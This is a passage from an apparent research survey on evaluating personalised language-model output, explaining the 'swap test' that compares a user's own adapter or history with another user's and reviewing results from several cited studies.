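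*Personalized RewardBench* measures whether an answer covers what the user wants, not whether it sounds like her. Classifiers that saw only function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the better answer 61% to 65% of the time, so the better and worse answers differ little in style. A method could score well on this benchmark and badly on LUAR, or the reverse.

Asking people about usefulness and style separately would help show which one a method improves. In the blind comparison in *Less Is Personal*, annotators answer separate questions about whether a text does its task, whether it matches the user's style and which text they prefer overall.

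### Swapping one user's model for another's

A *swap test* checks whether a model's advantage is specific to the user it was trained for. The tester gives the woman's prompts to another user's adapter and scores its drafts against her real reviews. If that adapter does as well as hers, both have learned something general.

Let $s(j,i)$ be the score of user $j$'s adapter on user $i$'s prompts and real texts, and let $j(i)$ be the user whose adapter replaces user $i$'s. The individual part of the gain, averaged over $N$ users, is then

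$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s(i,i) - s(j(i),i)\big]$$

Suppose the task adapter scores 0.290 on the woman's reviews, her own adapter scores 0.320, and another kettle reviewer's adapter scores 0.312. Her adapter improves on the task adapter by 0.030, but the other reviewer's adapter improves on it by 0.022, so only 0.008 of the gain depends on using her own adapter.

The test works with any score. It is especially helpful with LUAR, because the general difference between machine and human writing should lower both scores by about the same amount and so mostly cancel.

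The choice of the other user matters in a swap test, because a random user's topics differ too. In the news-sorting test by Romanova and colleagues, the model scored 10.1 points higher with the right user's history than with a random user's, but only 2.3 points higher than a separate model trained with no history. The other 7.8 points arose because the wrong history lowered the score, so a swap test also needs an unpersonalised model for comparison.

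They also compared each user's history with that of a similar user. The user's own history scored 3.2 points higher for people whose data were in the training set, and 0.65 points higher (interval −1.1 to 2.2) for new people. Testing a method by swapping the histories of users from the training set could therefore overstate how well it works for new users.

Romanova and colleagues also ran the swap on two writing tasks. The ROUGE-1 score for headlines was 0.192 with the user's own history and 0.186 with a random user's. For paper titles, both scores rounded to 0.501. The differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. This could mean that the model learned little about individual style or that ROUGE couldn't detect what it learned. Either way, a good ROUGE score on these tasks isn't evidence that the text reflects the individual user.

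That experiment used one model for everybody and changed only the history it received. *PRIME* (2025) describes swapping trained per-user adapters and their accompanying written profiles. The task was to predict which replies would persuade a particular user of an online debating forum. Accuracy fell with every replacement, and most when the replacement came from the most similar user. The paper's explanation is that users with similar histories can still be persuaded by different arguments, so the model confidently applies the wrong preferences. This is good evidence that the adapters and profiles contained personal information about users' choices, rather than about their writing.

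*Less Is Personal* also swaps users' records, in some cases for records with similar content, but keeps the language model fixed. Sawant compares the target with another blogger only for prompting. Ma and colleagues, who developed C-BPO, didn't try another user's adapter in their log-probability test.

Nobody appears to have run the full test on text generated by adapters that were trained with other users' text as negatives. The test would need little extra training, because OPPU, CoPE and C-BPO already produce an adapter for each test user. The main extra work would be generating each test text a second time with another user's adapter. For C-BPO, that adapter should belong to someone who writes about similar products, since random negatives may teach an adapter to avoid other users' topics as well as their style.
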